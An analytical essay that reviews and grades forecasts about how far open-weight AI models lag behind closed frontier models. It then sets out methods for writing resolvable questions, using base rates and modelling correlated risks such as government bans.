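On 4 April 2024, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, answered a government request for comments on open weights. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) warned that several pressures were "potentially increasing the lag time": training costs would exceed $1 billion within a few years, leading developers had stopped explaining their methods, good training data was getting scarce, and closed developers had begun selling cheap, fast models.

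Epoch AI's average lag has risen only from three months to four, which is too small a change to confirm the forecast. The pressures on costs and secrecy were real, but distillation and a group of strong Chinese developers worked against them. The point about prices turned out wrong, since closed tokens now cost several times as much as open ones. Withers' main example was Mistral, which had just withheld the weights of Mistral Large but went on to publish those of Large 4 in October 2026.

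Withers wrote that the lag "may" widen and gave no probability, so no outcome could prove the forecast wrong. It was still a better guide than Sernau's memo, because open models did stay behind.

On 23 July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg published an open letter recalling that Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix. He wrote that "AI will develop in a similar way" and that he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting the next year. Llama 4 fell well short of that in 2025, and Meta's strongest model is now closed.

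In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta could release its models openly because selling access to them was not its business. That reasoning from Meta's business model was sound at the time, but two years later Meta began selling access. His comparison with Linux gave no date, so his supporters can still say that it will come true, and Linux itself took about a decade to attract substantial investment from large companies.

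### The State of AI Report marks its own predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions each autumn and grades them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts since 2018, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that an open alternative to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model would surpass it "across a range of reasoning benchmarks". DeepSeek-R1 did so on three benchmarks within three months, according to the report's *The Calls We Got Right*. Cloutier and colleagues tested R1 on a different set of benchmarks and found that it scored 12.1 points below o1. By their measure, an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's first o1 release. The prediction was correct on either measure within the year it covered, and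 it is the clearest success among these forecasts.

The 2025 edition of the State of AI Report predicted that a major lab would lean "back into open-sourcing frontier models" to win over the American administration. For the prediction to count as a hit, the report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* required a major frontier lab to release or promise a model at or near the frontier and explicitly connect the decision to American competitiveness or policy. The editors then graded the prediction a hit, citing releases from Poolside and Nvidia and a commitment from Reflection. Those examples do not meet the standard, because Poolside and Reflection are start-ups and Nvidia had never leaned away from open models.

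Meta fits the prediction much better. It kept its best model closed in April 2026, promised open weights in August while asking Washington to support American open models, and published them in October. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave this prediction only a 15% chance in March 2026. The direction was right, but it is harder to establish whether Meta acted to please the administration, because it was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

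The report also counted as correct its 2018 prediction that a major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns. The graders gave it full credit because OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, although OpenAI's stated worry was misuse and it published the full model later that year.

### Questions that were hard to settle

Some forecasts failed because nobody had defined the outcome properly. Manifold's *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)?* defined winning by total output, real-world use and prestige. When 2025 ended, the moderators considered resolving it at 25%, which was open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens minus five points for lower prestige. A trader objected that OpenRouter had handled 137 trillion tokens in the whole year, while Google alone had claimed nearly a quadrillion in one month. The moderators then considered 5%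 and settled on 7%, the market's own price, so traders had ended up betting on each other's opinions.

*Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), on the forecasting site Metaculus, covered a series of years. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026. The yes is defensible if GPT-4o was the frontier on 1 January 2025, because DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 in Cloutier and colleagues' tests. It is hard to defend if the frontier was o1, which OpenAI had already released.

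A fixed target avoids that problem, but open models may be almost certain to reach it eventually, as they were with GPT-4. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a question on whether an open model would match GPT-4 before 2027, which resolved yes. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* needed a win in only one major benchmark category to resolve yes, and stood at 86% in February 2026. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' whole set of agent benchmarks 4.8 months after Opus came out. In Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA*, traders noticed that if all the best models got nearly every question right, the gap would vanish whatever happened to openness.

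### A trend line that reached its date

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as of June 2026. The line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin then mocked this result by repeating the calculation on 18 benchmarks, where the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately.

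Raschka measured the lag on 3 December using a related index and found that the best open model was 93 days behind. The straight-line forecast was therefore off by about three months and the flat forecast by less than two.

Cloutier and colleagues prefer to divide the history into eras. In each era, a closed developer makes an advance, others work out how it was done, and open models catch up. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up with the first model of the reasoning era and 4.8 months to catch up with the first model of the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. Another halving would bring it to about two and a half months, but the pattern rests on three eras, and they chose the models and benchmarks that define each one after seeing the outcome.

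### Forecasts that are still open

Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, made two of the forecasts below. FutureSearch, a company that produces forecasts with AI, made another.

| Question | Source | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will an open model reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos? | Sentinel | April 2026 | 15 December 2026 on average; 90% range May 2026 to May 2028 |
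| Will a Chinese model score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027? | Sentinel | Summer 2026 | 73% |
| Will an open-weight model lead a major general leaderboard on at least 25% of days in 2027? | FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* | Mid-2026 | 13% |
| Will open-source AI stay at least a year behind? | Manifold | March 2026 | 74% |
| Will open-source AI "win" by the end of 2028? | Manifold | March 2026 | 32% |

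Sentinel's April forecast of an open model at Mythos's level may already have come true, depending on what "level" means. One Sentinel forecaster later treated Mythos and Claude Fable 5 as roughly equal. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 41 days before the average forecast date, it scored above Fable 5 on Raschka's index. But Mythos's hacking ability alarmed governments, and K3.1 Pro may not match that ability because Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training. Sentinel's other question is about Chinese models, so a closed one from Alibaba would count.

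FutureSearch gave an open model a 35 to 45% chance of reaching first place in 2027, which none has done outright on a broad index. Its final forecast was a 13% chance of reaching first place and staying there for 91 days, so a model that got there would have about a one in three chance of staying that long. A typical leader keeps first place for about seven weeks, just over half as long. Both the chance of reaching first place and the chance of staying there look slightly high, given that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days in the agent era.

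The Manifold price of 74% is hard to reconcile with measured lags of around four months, unless traders were counting unreleased models.

#### Lambert's three classes

In a more detailed forecast in Interconnects in March 2026, Nathan Lambert expects models to fall into three classes. Closed models will do the most demanding office work and coding. Large open models will compete with them on the same tasks and work well for many uses, but not the hardest. Small open models will do narrow, repetitive jobs cheaply, often as tools for closed agents.

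Lambert wrote that the gap between open and closed models was "more likely to grow than shrink". Followers could once train on a closed model's complete answers, but the most valuable training material is now the simulated tasks developers use to train agents, which are easy to hide. Training is also moving into fields such as law and healthcare, where little of the data is on the public web. He thought open models could win outright only if progress stalled or open developers kept a scientific breakthrough secret from the leading labs.

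The three classes describe December 2026 well, with Claude Fable 5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Meta's small Muse Glimmer as examples. They would also have described most of 2025, so this is a weak test. The riskier claims have done less well so far. Lambert expected companies to become less open, but Meta then resumed publishing weights and Amazon released Ergo. The lag at release was also shorter for K3.1 Pro than for Kimi K3, although K3.1 Pro was still well behind the leader in December.

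In May, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that he was surprised the closed developers' larger computing budgets had not already widened the gap. He still expected American closed labs to pull ahead. He thought Chinese open developers could run short of money as early as late 2026, with the effect on their models showing three to nine months later, so nobody can fairly judge that prediction until some time in 2027. He also expected American open models to start regaining users from early 2027. Ergo and Muse Spark Open have since made this recovery more likely, though it also depends on Nvidia continuing to pay for open models.

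Ben Lorica, who writes the Gradient Flow newsletter, is more optimistic about open models. Lorica (2026), in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, expects them to beat closed models as Linux beat Solaris, Sun's version of Unix, because they only have to be good enough. Lorica admits a bias towards open source and doesn't say when open models will win or how to measure it.

### Writing a question that can be settled

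A forecaster first has to choose whether to forecast the lag, the number of developers that publish their flagship, or the open share of use. A question about flagships might be, "On 31 December 2027, how many of the eight developers that published their flagships in early December 2026 will have published the weights of their most capable text model?"

That still leaves gaps. Z.ai, one of the eight, launched GLM 5.4 in late November 2026 and said it planned to publish the weights later, as Willison noted at the time. Until it does, the count is eight or seven, depending on whether a promise to publish is enough. For this question, a sensible rule would count a model only if anyone can download it on the day, even under a restrictive licence. That would exclude promised weights and models available only to selected customers. The rule would also drop a developer that has merged into another.

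A rule for measuring the lag could use Epoch AI's method and average the daily lag over all of 2027. It would need a fallback in case Epoch AI changes its index. A rule for measuring use should name one source, such as OpenRouter's tokens for the last full week of November, and the result should not be treated as describing the whole market.

### Starting from a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. The obvious base rate for the lag is the average of about four months. The past year's growth on OpenRouter is a poor guide to the open share of use, because that share rose from 31% to 78% and cannot rise by as much again.

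A forecaster can count how often developers have stopped publishing the weights of their flagship models. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases gives approximate starting dates.

| Developer | Began | Stopped | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | February 2023 | April 2026 | 3.2 |
| Mistral | September 2023 | February 2024 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek | May 2024 | – | 2.6 |
| MiniMax | June 2025 | – | 1.5 |
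| Moonshot | July 2025 | – | 1.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2025 | – | 1.4 |

Two developers stopped publishing over a combined 10.5 years, a rate of about 19% a year. The table leaves out Alibaba because its record is mixed. Counting it as a developer that published from September 2024 and stopped a year later with the closed Qwen3-Max would raise the rate to 26%. With only two cases, the true chance that a given developer stops could easily be from about 2% to 50% a year. Developers that stop can also start again, as Mistral did, and new publishers such as Amazon can replace those that leave.

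The forecaster then adjusts the base rate for current conditions. Suppose, using an invented number, that a draft export law is twice as likely to appear before a year in which a developer stops as before a year in which it carries on. The appearance of a draft law would then double the odds of stopping from 19:81 to 38:81, a probability of about 32%.

### Conditions to watch

In the table, a plus sign means the condition raises the quantity, and a minus sign means it lowers it. A plus in the lag column means a less open frontier, because the lag is longer. The signs are judgements based on how each part of the industry makes money.

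| Condition | Lag | Number of open flagships | Open share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing delays or blocks new releases | + | − | − |
| Washington stops American companies using Chinese models | 0 | − | − |
| Training costs outgrow open developers' income | + | − | − |
| Nvidia or another rich sponsor loses interest | + | − | 0 |
| Advanced chips stay scarce in China | + | + | Unclear |
| An open developer catches up with the leaders | − | − | Unclear |
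| Developers wait longer between launch and publishing weights | + | 0 | − |
| Closed developers hide more of what followers could copy | + | 0 | − |
| Companies automate more repetitive work | 0 | 0 | + |
| More hosts compete to run open models cheaply | 0 | − | + |

Several conditions push the three quantities in different directions. Competition between hosts, for example, raises the use of open models but may reduce the number of open flagships by cutting what their developers earn.

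The US government sent mixed signals in 2026. After the distillation accusation against Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions would be "on the table", according to Lawfare. By September, Mozilla reported that Washington had debated a ban on Chinese open models and decided against it. A forecaster who changed the probability of a ban after each statement would have raised it in July and lowered it within weeks, so a signed rule should count for much more than an official's remark.

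The delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights is easier to observe. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled its weights for 27 July, 11 days later. Each extra week of delay adds a week to the lag at release, and a long delay may be an early sign that the developer is reconsidering whether to release the weights.

### When one decision can stop every supplier

With many open developers, others may keep releasing weights if one stops, but this is less likely if the reason it stopped also applies to them.

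In this invented example, five labs supply all the open flagships, and each has a 30% chance of stopping within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If there is also a 15% chance of a single government decision that would stop all five, the chance that none is left rises to about 15%, more than sixty times as high.

In the second case, each lab can still have a 30% chance of stopping. There is a 15% chance that the government's decision stops all five, and if the government does nothing, each lab has about an 18% chance of stopping on its own. The expected number of labs that stop is 1.5 in both cases, so a forecast of the average would not reveal the difference. But the chance that all five continue is 17% if they are independent and 32% if they share the government risk.

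Suppliers in other countries remove most of this danger. If two of the five labs are outside that government's reach, and each still has its own 30% chance of stopping, the chance that all five stop falls from about 15% to 1.4%.

The real industry is closer to this last case, because four of the eight developers in the flagship count are Western. But the four Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, and Webster says Beijing could stop them, although its draft rules from October would not do so.

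A ban would increase the lag gradually, because K3.1 Pro would still be available. Raschka's figures put American open models about three months behind Chinese ones. If Beijing barred all new releases on 1 July 2027, when the lag was four months, the lag would grow by a month every month until October, when an American model would match the last Chinese release. It would then stay at about seven months. The average for 2027 would be 5.1 months, compared with 4 without the ban. A forecaster who gives the ban a 15% chance should not publish only the weighted average of 4.2 months, because neither outcome would produce that figure.

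### Few cases and moving parts

The history of open-weight models covers less than four years and about a dozen important developers. Meta alone supplied much of the evidence before 2025, and it has changed course at least twice. Nobody can tell from so few cases whether Meta's decisions came from its market position or its chief executive's preferences.

Historical analogies are weaker evidence than they seem, because people choose them after seeing how they ended. Lorica remembers watching Linux displace Solaris, but someone who watched Linux fail to displace Windows on office computers in the same years could predict the opposite with equal confidence. An analogy is more useful if the forecaster chooses the features to compare in advance, such as whether users can combine their improvements or how much a new version costs. On both features, open weights look less like Linux than most optimists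 suggest.

The industry also changes while people are forecasting it. FutureSearch partly based its 13% on Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark 1.1 closed, and Meta published the next version's weights a few months later. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote that the industry had changed while his team was mapping it. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average time between new leading models fell from 213 days in the first era to 51 in the current one, so a four-month lag now spans more releases than it used to.

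A forecaster can reduce errors by looking ahead one year instead of five and listing the assumptions that would cancel the forecast if they failed, such as Meta continuing to sell access to its best model. An analysis of who profits will still miss some events, such as thefts and leaks. One of the State of AI Report's predictions for 2027 is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model. In 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA weights only with approved researchers, and someone leaked them publicly within about a week.
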